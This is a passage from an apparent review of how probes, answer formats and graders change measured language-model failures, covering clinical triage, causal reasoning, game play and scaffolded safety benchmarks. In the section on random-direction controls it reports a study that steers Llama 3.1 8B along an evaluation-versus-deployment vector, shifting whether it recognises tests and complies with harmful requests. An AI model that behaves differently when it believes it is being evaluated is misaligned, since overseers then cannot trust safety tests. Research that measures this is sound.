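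Geometry explains why a trained probe can use information that doesn't affect the model's own answer. A choice among four options depends on only three independent differences between logits, and each difference depends on one direction in the final vector, which has thousands of dimensions. A change at right angles to all three directions leaves the choice unchanged, but a probe can still use it.

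That freedom also makes the comparison uneven, since the probe uses thousands of numbers and the rule only three. Peng and Nuchged replaced the linear rule with a small neural network, and the probe still did better in every combination, by 0.5 to 34.6 points. They also searched an earlier layer for three directions outside those that the output matrix uses for the options. A decoder limited to these three directions recognized the emotions of new speakers with 48.1% to 94.9% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing. Some of this accuracy came from simple acoustic features, such as loudness and pitch. After they removed everything that twenty acoustic measurements could predict, accuracy was 34.7% to 75.2%.

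One experiment tested whether the models use this information. It paired recordings of the same speaker saying the same words with different emotions, then replaced part of the activation from one recording with the corresponding part from the other. Replacing the part aligned with the output matrix's rows for the options changed the answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than replacing a random part of the same size. Replacing the part along the best emotion directions outside those rows changed the answer at most 2.1 points more often than the random replacement, and moved answers significantly towards the other recording's emotion in only one of the ten combinations.

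Even in that case, Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, the replacement rarely changed the model's top option. Peng and Nuchged found that at layer 20, where it worked best, it shifted the logits by 0.19 towards the other emotion. They replaced only four directions at a time, so the models could still use emotional information spread over many more. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model with a large readout-coverage gap has reached the right answer and then fails to give it. The probe may have assembled that answer from information the model mostly doesn't use.

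### When the internal reading moves and the answer doesn't

*Gathered, Not Admitted* gives a starker example from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The prompt contains a passage and a table that assigns a letter to each of four languages, and the model has to give the letter for the passage's language. The patches came from runs with a passage in a different language. If the model adopted that language and looked it up in its own table, it would give the letter for that language, which is wrong for the passage in its prompt.

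Patching the attention output at layer 39 clearly moved the lens reading towards the donor's language, but the model switched to the predicted letter in only 1 of 80 pairs. Patching the full state at the same layer and positions made the model switch in 29. These are two of the three patches compared earlier, which moved the lens almost equally far but the output margin by very different amounts. The attention patch therefore had some effect on the output, but rarely enough to change the answer.

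The shift in the lens reading also poorly predicted the shift in the margin on individual trials. Across trials, the correlation between the two shifts ranged from 0.08 to 0.27 for the three patches tested.

The same study used one linear probe to identify the language, out of twenty, under several versions of the prompt. The probe was right 80.8% of the time when the prompt asked for the language, and still 57.5% of the time when the prompt asked only whether the passage contained a question mark, which the model could answer without identifying the language. So when a probe succeeds but the model answers wrongly, that is weak evidence that the model had worked out the answer and failed to say it.

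### A gap that outlasts a change of wording

*Causal Tongue-Tie* tests whether the gap between a probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers depends on the words the model has to answer with. Its 80 main items contradict common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. Across nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was right at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' Yes/No answers were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time.

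The probe passed a control in the style of Hewitt and Liang. The researchers gave each pair of cause and effect a random label, and control probes predicted these labels with an average accuracy of 64% to 69%. They could beat chance by memorizing, because 13 of the 31 pairs appeared in both the training and the test items.

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the whole gap for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The model answered "Yes" to 70% of the items, when "Yes" was correct for 47.5%. If its scores had ranked the items perfectly and only the threshold had been wrong, its average accuracy over the "Yes" items and the "No" items would have been about 79%. Its actual average was 51%, no better than guessing. A misplaced threshold could still explain the whole gap for two other models, which answered "Yes" every time.

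The researchers then asked the 7-billion-parameter model to answer with "True" or "False", with the Chinese equivalents of "yes" and "no", or with a letter standing for "Yes" or "No". Accuracy stayed below 40% with each wording, at least 59.5 points lower than the probe's, so the gap does not depend on the English words "Yes" and "No".

However, the affirmative answer was correct for every item in this test, so a general leaning towards "no" would lower accuracy under all the wordings. Recalibrating the answers did not settle whether this had happened. A single threshold separated the calibration items perfectly, so the fitted curve became a hard threshold far below zero. The researchers dismiss this as an artifact, but it would also be expected if the scores ranked the items well and the original threshold was badly placed.

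Changing the question closed the gap. When the options were an arrow from the cause to the effect and an arrow in the opposite direction, the same model chose correctly 98.8% of the time. The correct arrow was always option A, so a bias toward that letter may have helped, although the model usually rejected option A when it stood for "Yes". The new question is also easier in one respect, because the model only has to choose the arrow's direction, not decide whether there is an arrow.

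The most serious doubt is that the probe may have detected the format of the question instead of the answer, since the researchers acknowledge that their original labels partly coincide with the format. They rely more on a better-controlled test with six kinds of story, which separates direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe was right on every item of that test, which supports the claim that the activations encode causal direction. But the model's Yes/No answers were also right on every item, so the test shows no gap between the probe and the model's own answers.

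### A gap measured in payoff

Another way to avoid comparing unlike scores is to measure what each side would earn. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had models play repeated games with two actions, A and B, against an opponent who chose between them with fixed probabilities. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history of play. A probe on the activations just before each move estimated q, the probability that the opponent would play A. The researchers then calculated what each action would earn on average:

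expected payoff of A = q · payoff(A against A) + (1 − q) · payoff(A against B)

They did the same for B and took the action the probe rated better. In 1,000 games with random payoffs, Llama 3.1 70B's own play covered 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play. Acting on the probe's estimate would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance, for a total of about 97.5%.

Across the three models tested, acting on the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. This figure makes the gap look larger than it is, because the researchers scored the model's play by its probabilities. A model that gives the better action a probability of 99% still earns slightly less than a rule that always takes it. But the researchers reached the same conclusion when they scored only the model's most likely action.

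Payoff measures the probe and the model's answer in the same unit, but the comparison is still unequal because an outside program did the arithmetic for the probe, while the model had to do its own. In about half of all games with independent random payoffs, one action is better whatever the opponent does. The example prompt in the paper is such a game, since B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. B is the better choice there whatever the model believes about the opponent, so a model that plays A has failed to compare the payoffs in its prompt.

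A linear predictor that used only the game history, and so did little more than count past moves, estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe. The models would also have earned higher payoffs by acting on the beliefs they stated when asked than they did with their own play. Much of the lost payoff therefore seems to come from the models not acting on their beliefs, rather than from a gap between what they represent and what they can report.

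Some of the gap between the models' beliefs and actions comes from the answer letters. When the best action was A, the models often gave it a probability above 90%, but they gave B much less when B was best. Swapping the labels showed that the models preferred the letter itself, not the option's position. Sobotka and colleagues also put the probe's estimate into the prompt, which made the choice between the letters more balanced but did not consistently raise payoffs. In GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations they could not read, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

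## A reported gap in clinical triage, measured several ways

Triage means deciding from a patient's account how urgently the patient needs care. Three studies from 2026 tested language models on triage with different readouts, and the models' apparent failures grew, shrank or changed direction depending on the readout.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's free-text replies caught 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. A linear probe on the model's activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtracted the percentage of hazards caught from the probe's AUROC, expressed as 98.2%, and reported a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

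### What makes up the 53 points

The 45.1% figure depends on a list of phrases. Basu and colleagues asked Qwen whether each message contained a hazard and what to do about it, then searched the reply for phrases such as "call 911", "urgent care" or "call your doctor". A reply with none of the listed phrases counted as a miss. The list omits "contact doctor", which the prompt gave as an example of an action, and "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which is natural wording when the prompt says that a care coordinator has passed on the message. The hazards also include 21 privacy cases, where good advice might not involve a doctor. The list can produce false detections too, since a reply saying "there is no need to call 911" would count as detecting a hazard.

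A refined parser raised the measured share of hazards caught to 72.9% (105 of 144). This narrowed the gap from 53.1 to 25.3 points, so the original parser accounted for slightly more than half of it. Basu and colleagues report this among their limitations and in an appendix, but still give the 53.1-point figure in their abstract and conclusion.

The remaining 25-point gap is still between a ranking score and a detection rate, which depends on a threshold and ignores false alarms. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of hazards flagged and the share of harmless cases passed. With the original parser, Qwen flagged 45.1% of the hazards and passed 84.4% of the harmless cases, for an AUROC of 0.65.

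The origin of the cases creates another problem. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, but 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US insurance program for people with low incomes. A classifier that saw only the source, and called every physician-written case a hazard, would score

AUROC = (132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 ≈ 0.83

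This figure follows from Basu and colleagues' table of cases, though they do not give it themselves. The first three rows of the table below are calculated from their counts, and the last two are results they report.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every case harmless | 64.0% | 0.50 |
| Looks only at the source | 80.0% | 0.83 |
| Qwen's replies, original parser | 70.3% | 0.65 |
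| Probe at the earliest layer | 95.5% | 0.96 |
| Probe at the best layer | 96.3% | 0.98 |

The best probe was 26 percentage points more accurate than Qwen's replies, even before any correction of the parser. The replies also did worse than a rule that ignores the message's content.

The source of the cases cannot explain all of the probe's success, however. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked the harmless case above the hazard in only about 1.8% of pairs containing one of each. A physician wrote both cases in 24% of these pairs. Even if all the errors were in that group, the probe would have ordered about 92% of its pairs correctly. Qwen's replies to the physician-written cases score only 0.57 with the original parser, so a gap remains within that source. For the real messages, which include just 12 hazards, the probe's AUROC could be as low as 0.70 by the same reasoning. These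 limits are approximate because the published AUROC comes from cross-validation. Basu and colleagues do not break down the results by source for either the probe or the refined parser.

The probe already scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, which raises a different doubt. Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens of the prompt, and at that layer the average is not much more than a summary of which words the message contains. Most of the information the probe needs is therefore in the message's vocabulary, and later layers add little that it can use. This result does not show that the model internally classified the case as dangerous and then omitted this from its answer.

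### Four attempts to correct the misses

Basu and colleagues then tried four ways to make models detect hazards they had missed. The first used a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that a researcher can set by hand. They set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to various levels. In Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder to hold 20 hazard-related features at their average level in detected hazards. The other two methods, which they call activation patching and steering with a truthfulness separator vector, are nearly the same. Both took the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards, scaled it to length one, and added the resulting vector at the last token, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. A useful intervention should correct misses without making the model miss hazards it had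 already detected.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | not reported |
| Vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
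| Vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

The Steerling result comes from switching the hazard concepts off, which would not be expected to help a model notice hazards, and switching off random concepts corrected more misses. The Qwen vectors look better at high strength. At strength 5, the layer 23 vector gained a net 10 detections, while a random direction lost a net 6. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

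A change in decoding may explain the results at strength 1. Basu and colleagues counted Qwen's 79 misses and 65 detections from replies sampled at a temperature of 1, but they used greedy decoding when they added the vectors. A case near the boundary could therefore switch between missed and detected even without steering. At strength 1, both vectors and the random direction corrected 5 to 7 misses and lost 5 to 7 detections, which is roughly what the change in decoding alone might produce. The paper gives no counts for greedy replies without steering, so the size of this effect is unknown.

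The autoencoder result is hard to interpret because nothing changed, even when Basu and colleagues doubled the level of the features. They suggest that later layers compensated. But the method also replaces the layer's activations with the autoencoder's approximation, which would normally change some of the wording in replies of up to 300 tokens. The random control left every classification unchanged too. The edit may therefore not have reached the generated text, and comparing the output logits with and without it would have shown whether it did.

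Basu and colleagues also used the logit lens at the last token of the prompt to track words such as "911", "emergency" and "ambulance". Even for detected hazards, the average rank of these words in the final layer was 13,380 out of 152,064. They conclude that the model handles hazards through distributed representations rather than token probabilities. A simpler explanation is that the lens at that position shows candidates for the first token of the reply, and few replies would open with "ambulance".

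### Whether the parser affects both arms equally

Basu and colleagues argue that the parser's weakness does not bias their estimates of the interventions' effects, because it applies equally to steered and unsteered replies. That would be true if the error were constant, but it depends on a reply's wording, which steering can change.

The refined parser leaves 39 misses in Qwen, so in at least 40 of the original 79 the model had recommended action in other words. A steered reply that repeated that advice counted as an uncorrected error, while one that told the patient to "call your doctor" instead of to contact the healthcare provider counted as a correction, although the advice had not improved. The 19 corrections at strength 10 could include about half of the 39 remaining misses or none of them. The paper's figure of 76% of errors left uncorrected is therefore weak evidence of how many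 dangerous replies steering could repair.

The parser also affected the interventions, because Basu and colleagues used its labels to choose which activations to average when building the vectors. More than half of the "missed" group did not belong there according to the refined parser, so the vectors may partly represent a difference between styles of advice. Rescoring the saved replies would correct the counts, but measuring how well properly built vectors work would require building new ones and running the interventions again.

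### The same emergencies in four formats

Basu and colleagues tested only free text, though they describe the gap as robust to evaluation format. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) varied the format in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They were responding to a *Nature Medicine* article which reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. The service had to answer with a letter from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now). The figure comes from four written cases, or vignettes, each in 16 variants, and 28 of the 33 under-triaged answers concerned asthma.

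In the first version of their study, from March 2026, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five leading models on 17 scenarios of their own. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style format and 70.1% when the models answered patient-style messages in free text. On an asthma case, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recommended emergency care in 10 of 75 runs when they had to answer with a letter, and in all 75 when they wrote freely. Two Claude models recommended it in every run in both formats. The paper's title attributed the errors to the evaluation format rather than the models' capability.

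For the current version of their paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran six models on 60 vignettes from the original benchmark, and the main result changed direction. Accuracy was 81.8% with the original format and 78.7% when the models gave free-text answers to the same facts in a patient's words. The researchers write that their data do not support the general claim that natural interaction rescues triage. They also narrowed the title, because their design cannot show that failures come from format rather than capability.

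They also examined the four emergencies behind the 51.6% in each format. Two concern diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and two concern asthma. The table shows how often the models recommended the emergency room. Two judge models scored the free-text replies, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

| Vignette | Original format | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, one letter |
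|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with lab results | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

One could cite the fourth column to report that leading models miss half of all emergencies, or the second to report that they miss one in six. But among the free-text replies to the patient's wording, every answer scored below D was scored C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the patient described symptoms of ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency room if the values were high or the patient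 could not check them. The judges were told to score the main recommendation and disregard the contingencies, so they often scored this advice as C. When asked for a single letter after the same message, the models chose D every time.

Part of the change therefore comes from scoring. The clearest sign is in the third column, where one judge found an emergency recommendation in 1 of 6 replies about ketoacidosis and the other found it in 5 of the same 6. The under-triage rate in that column is 46% or 25%, depending on the judge, although both judges scored the same text.

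The rest may come from elicitation, because the models produced new answers in each format. A model that has to commit to one letter may choose more cautiously than one that can attach conditions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison combines the two effects, but elsewhere in the discussion they attribute the changing rate to the measurement, arguing that the clinical content of the advice stays the same. The experiment cannot establish that the content stays the same, because a bare letter has no further content to compare.

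The answer format mattered much less across all 60 vignettes than it did for these four. Free text lowered accuracy by about one percentage point with the original wording (81.4% to 80.6% on matched runs) and by nearly six with the patient's wording (84.4% to 78.7%). Requiring the models to answer with a letter made them look better on average here, although it had made three models look worse in the first version.

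Some of the replies scored as errors may also be acceptable. In a small audit, a clinician rated the advice as safe in 20 of 23 sampled replies, and on the contested cases the clinician's own choice matched one of the benchmark's accepted answers less than half the time. About 60% of the free-text replies gave advice that depended on information the patient had not provided, and 37% asked a question. In ordinary use the patient could answer, but the benchmark scores the first reply as final.

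### Where the format effect arises

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) later looked inside smaller models for the source of these differences. Their paper, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, describes two hypotheses. Under the representation-shift hypothesis, the answer options change how the model represents the patient's case. Under the output-mapping hypothesis, the model represents the case the same way but turns it into an answer differently.

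They gave three open models the same 60 cases, written in a patient's words, and used greedy decoding. The clinical text was identical in both formats, and the letter version added only a block of 50 to 60 tokens containing the instruction and the four options. To check whether the models preferred particular letters, they also tried all 23 other ways of assigning the letters to the options.

| Model | One letter, original order | One letter, reshuffled | Free text |
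|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81.7% | 76.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 75.4% | 68.3% |

The 4-billion-parameter Gemma did 17 points better answering in free text than answering with a letter, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did 10 points worse. With 60 cases, both differences are statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference for Qwen is not. Separate studies of the two Gemma models would have reached opposite conclusions about whether multiple choice makes a model look better or worse.

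Reshuffling the options removes almost the whole gap for the smaller Gemma. Before reshuffling, in 13 of the 14 cases that it got right only in free text, the model chose B, a doctor in the next few weeks, when the correct answer was C, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A fixed bias toward the letter B does not explain this, because after reshuffling the model chose the same letter as before in 22.4% of runs, slightly below the 25% expected by chance, and the same recommendation in 64.5%. It mostly followed the content of the options, but something about the original pairing of letters and options caused errors in close cases. This fits the earlier evidence that binding an option to its letter is a separate step, and is the study's strongest support for output mapping.

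The same explanation does not work for the other two models. According to the study's table, reshuffling lowered the larger Gemma's accuracy by about 5 points and left Qwen's almost unchanged, while the paper's text gives drops of 2.8 and 2.2 points. Both models still did better with letters than in free text. Conditional answers don't explain the difference either. Both judges found no single recommendation in four of the larger Gemma's replies, but the usual scoring had counted all four as correct. Most cases that changed between formats moved by one level of urgency, and the judges' reading of the prose may have caused some of those moves.

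Fraile Navarro and colleagues next trained probes to detect whether the accepted answers for a case included the emergency room. They applied the probes to the case text and to the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model | Case text, letter | Case text, free text | Last token, letter | Last token, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.962 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
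| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.485 |

The first two columns could hardly have differed, so their close match is little evidence against a representation shift. In these models, the activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point. The options came after the case, so they could not affect the activations over the case text. The remaining differences come from rounding and from how Qwen's tokenizer splits the final punctuation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees some of the similarity. A representation shift could appear in the case text only if the instruction came before the case. They tried that order in the smaller Gemma, but only to predict which answers would change between right and wrong, and they report no urgency probe for it.

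The signal is weaker at the last token, where the formats can differ. But it weakens by similar amounts in both formats, so this loss alone cannot explain why accuracy differs between them. In Qwen, the probe performs at chance there, although the model's next token was an acceptable letter in 75% of cases, which would be difficult without any information about urgency. The probe read layer 31 of 36 through a sparse autoencoder with a reconstruction error of about 34%. The autoencoder may have lost the information, or the last five layers may have brought it in from the case text.

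The 53-point gap may also depend on the choice of tokens to probe. Basu and colleagues averaged activations over the whole prompt, including the case text, where urgency is easiest to decode. If probing only the last token lowered performance as much in their Qwen model as it did here, the gap between the probe and the replies would have been smaller.

Other readings of the last token also point to the answer options. Features that respond to medical content were active on the case text but inactive at the last token. Features that peak on the instruction and options made up more than 90% of the direct contributions to the letter logits in both Gemma models. In the larger model, the tool by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that puts activations into words described the last token mainly as part of a quiz in all 60 cases, with the medical content secondary. That description is reasonable because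 the model is about to write a letter, but it does not show that the model has stopped using the medical content. Other features may carry the same information, and later layers can still retrieve it.

Interventions that could have provided causal evidence had almost no effect. In the smaller Gemma, Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the three features most closely aligned with the difference between formats, and separately subtracted the average difference at several strengths. These interventions changed 0 to 2 of the 60 letter answers. But removing the features changed the activations by only about 0.4% of their size on average, and the strongest subtraction changed them by about 7%. Counting changed letters may also have missed smaller shifts in the logits. The null result leaves the cause unresolved, and the researchers treat these features as a way to read the model rather than control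 it.

Because the case text comes first, its activations are fixed before the options appear, so the format effect in this experiment must arise afterwards. This is broadly consistent with output mapping, but it follows mostly from the order of the prompt. The options could still change how the model combines the facts of the case at later tokens, which would be more than a change of label. In free text, the model also computes over every sentence it writes, and a comparison at the last token of the prompt misses that computation.

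One failure persisted in every format. Only the emergency room was acceptable in four cases, and the smaller Gemma got all four wrong, whether it answered with a letter or in free text. When the letters were reshuffled, it chose the emergency room in 2 of 1,380 runs. A probe on its activations over the case text still identified emergency cases with an AUROC above 0.95, so this looks like a real gap between the information in the activations and the model's recommendations, although four cases are limited evidence.

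## Tests that separate an effect of the measurement from a property of the model

Several of the triage comparisons changed more than one thing at a time, such as the answer format and the grader, so they could not show which change mattered. A crossed design avoids this problem by applying every intervention to the same questions and measuring each intervention under every readout.

### Crossing interventions with readouts

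A small crossed design might compare an unchanged model, a steering vector and a random vector of the same length, each measured by forced choice and by graded free text. The researcher should fix the layer and strength in advance, because settings tuned on one readout will tend to favor it. The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is how much the vector's effect differs between the readouts:

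interaction = effect under forced choice − effect under free text

| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both readouts change in the same direction | The vector affects something that both depend on. A difference in size may come from the scale. |
| Only one readout changes | The vector may work in only one format, or the other readout may be too insensitive to detect its effect. |
| The readouts change in opposite directions | They do not simply measure one tendency with different sensitivity. |
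| The random vector has the same effect as the real one | The readout is responding to general disturbance. |
| Neither readout changes | Nothing, unless another intervention has shown that both readouts can change. |

### An interaction that depends on the scale

Suppose a vector raises the share of cautious answers from 50% to 80% in forced choice and from 2% to 7.5% in free text. The effect is larger in forced choice if measured in percentage points, larger in free text if measured as a ratio of shares, and about the same in both if measured as a ratio of odds.

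| Scale | Forced choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +30 | +5.5 |
| Ratio of the shares | 1.6 | 3.75 |
| Ratio of the odds | 4 | 4 |

Subtracting the shares makes the vector seem much more effective in forced choice, dividing them makes it seem more effective in free text, and comparing the odds makes it seem equally effective in both. By the sigmoid formula, multiplying the odds by four adds 1.39 to the logit difference, whatever its starting value.

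The equal odds ratios do not prove that the vector does the same thing in both formats. A free-text reply depends on many tokens, so its log odds are not the logit difference of a single choice. Averaging across questions can also distort the odds ratio. Suppose an intervention multiplies the odds by four on every question, but half the questions start at 10% and half at 90%. The average rises from 50% to 64%, and the odds calculated from those averages rise by a factor of only 1.8. Comparing the odds question by question is safer.

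Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which recall drops more between 5 and 20 seconds in one condition than in another. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how the quality of the stored information relates to the probability of recall. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. Two implied faster forgetting in that condition, one implied equally fast forgetting in both, and one implied slower forgetting.

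An interaction is removable if rescaling the values without changing their order can make it disappear. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100-kilometer trip, the same 10 km/h increase saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h but about 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70.

Loftus argues that a researcher who knows only that the measured result rises with the underlying quantity can interpret only crossover interactions. In these, the order of the results for one variable depends on the level of the other. For example, a vector might raise a score in one model and lower it in another.

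This rule assumes that all the results share one scale, but results from two readouts may not. Suppose the forced-choice result rises from 20% to 60% and the free-text result rises from 40% to 50%. Although the lines cross, a single increase in caution could produce both changes if each readout's result rises with caution along its own curve. A researcher who does not know these curves can therefore rely only on the direction of each change when comparing two readouts.

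### Patterns that no rescaling removes

Suppose one vector changes only the forced-choice result and another changes only the free-text result. Psychologists call this a double dissociation and have often taken it as evidence of two separate processes. *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) argues that a single process can produce the same pattern. For example, a moderately cautious model might nearly always pick the cautious option from a list but almost never give a cautious answer in free text. A vector that reduced its caution would then mainly change the forced-choice result, and one that increased it would mainly change the free-text result.

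They propose looking instead for a reversed association, which they define as any nonmonotonic relation between two tasks. Detecting one requires at least three conditions. Suppose that at zero, medium and high steering strength, the forced-choice result is 50%, 65% and 80%, while the free-text result is 2%, 10% and 4%. Both results rise between zero and medium strength, but between medium and high the forced-choice result rises while the free-text result falls. No single tendency could produce this pattern if each result only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the tendency grows.

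Raj's results on hallucination may be a real example. The multiple-choice score rose as steering changed from against hallucination to towards it, while the free-text grade was higher with steering in either direction than without steering. With so few prompts, this could be noise. If not, the grade may depend on something besides the tendency that the multiple-choice score measures, such as damage to the text. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* points out that a nonmonotonic relation can also mean that the assumption of monotonic curves was wrong.

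### Controls, repeated runs and graders

A positive control is an intervention that should change every readout. In the example above, it could be a plain instruction to be cautious. If the instruction changes the forced choice but not the free-text grade, the grade is probably too insensitive, and its lack of change under the vector is only weak evidence that the vector has no effect on free-text answers.

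Steering with random directions tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined this control with several readouts. They built a vector from the difference between prompts that resemble tests and prompts that resemble real use, and added it to three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Steering lowered the model's AUROC for recognizing transcripts of evaluations by up to 0.123. It also changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, raising it when they steered towards "evaluation" and lowering it when they steered towards "deployment". Matched random vectors reproduced neither effect. However, the steering vector could still be pushing the model towards one answer, and ruling that out requires control questions like those in the concept-injection experiments.

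Repeating a test unchanged shows how much its result varies between runs. Nayan and colleagues repeatedly ran an identical set of 120 harmless prompts, and the measured rates differed by at most 0.83 percentage points, or one prompt in 120. However, models rarely refuse harmless prompts, so the rates had little room to vary. Harmful requests that a model refuses about half the time would be a harder test.

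Agreement between graders needs to be checked in every experimental condition, because graders that agree in one can disagree in another. Nayan and colleagues scored 35 models' replies to harmful requests with a keyword search and with an LLM judge. On the original prompts, the average compliance rate was 17.9% by keyword search and 18.0% by the judge. When the prompt presented the request as a real situation, the keyword rate fell only to 17.3%, but the judge's fell to 12.2%. Across the 140 combinations of model and framing, the judge's scores showed 21 significant effects and the keyword search's showed one.

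### A scaffold effect that was partly a format effect

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, divides up its tasks or calls it several times. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models from February 2026 on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. Two lowered the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point each. The third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%.

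In map-reduce, the model splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the answers in a final call. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. Gringras recorded the inputs and found answer options in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but only 8 of 423 inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions. The options appeared again in the input to the final call.

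Gringras then restored the options in every call and reran 200 questions about social bias and common misconceptions. The table gives the number of safe answers.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
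| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers across the five models, about 60%. An earlier forum post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, concluded that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding". The revised paper is rightly more cautious, because the restored options came with an instruction to consider them, which may have helped by itself, and restoring them did not help Llama 4.

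Gringras also crossed scaffold with format, giving five models the same 220 questions as multiple choice and as free text. These are the shares of safe or correct answers.

| Format | Direct | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Free text | 76.6% | 76.1% |

Here the format affects the results, while the scaffold has little effect. But this scaffold gave the full question to every call, so it left out the step in the original map-reduce that had removed the options. A complete test would run the original map-reduce in both formats.

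The format effect also includes any effect of changing the grader, because a program extracted the multiple-choice letters while an LLM judge graded the free text. Free text scored 19.6 points higher than multiple choice on resistance to sycophancy but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, which suggests the judge was not lenient on everything. It could still have been lenient on particular benchmarks, since each had its own grading instructions. Multiple-choice scores also changed between the forum post and the revised paper. For social bias, the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the free-text score stayed at 99.2%, and the reported gap between formats fell from 16.2 points to 4.8.

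On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 but raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The questions and scoring were the same, so no rescaling can remove this crossover interaction. The average over five models rose by only 0.4 points.

### The label as part of the readout

Researchers who compare graders also have to decide what counts as a positive case. Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, scored 720 replies under two labels. "Exposure" means the prompt was designed to induce a trait such as sycophancy, and "manifestation" means the trait appeared in the reply. Only 61.4% of replies to such prompts showed the trait.

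Shin compared two graders, a classifier trained on the activations of a small "auditor" model (146 million parameters) and a frontier model acting as a judge. The table gives their AUROC for each label, with the auditor first.

| Form of the graders' output | Exposure | Manifestation | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the auditor, verdict from the judge | 0.804 and 0.718 | 0.690 and 0.811 | 0.207 |
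| Scores from both | 0.804 and 0.834 | 0.690 and 0.958 | 0.237 |
| Verdicts from both | 0.736 and 0.718 | 0.660 and 0.811 | 0.169 |

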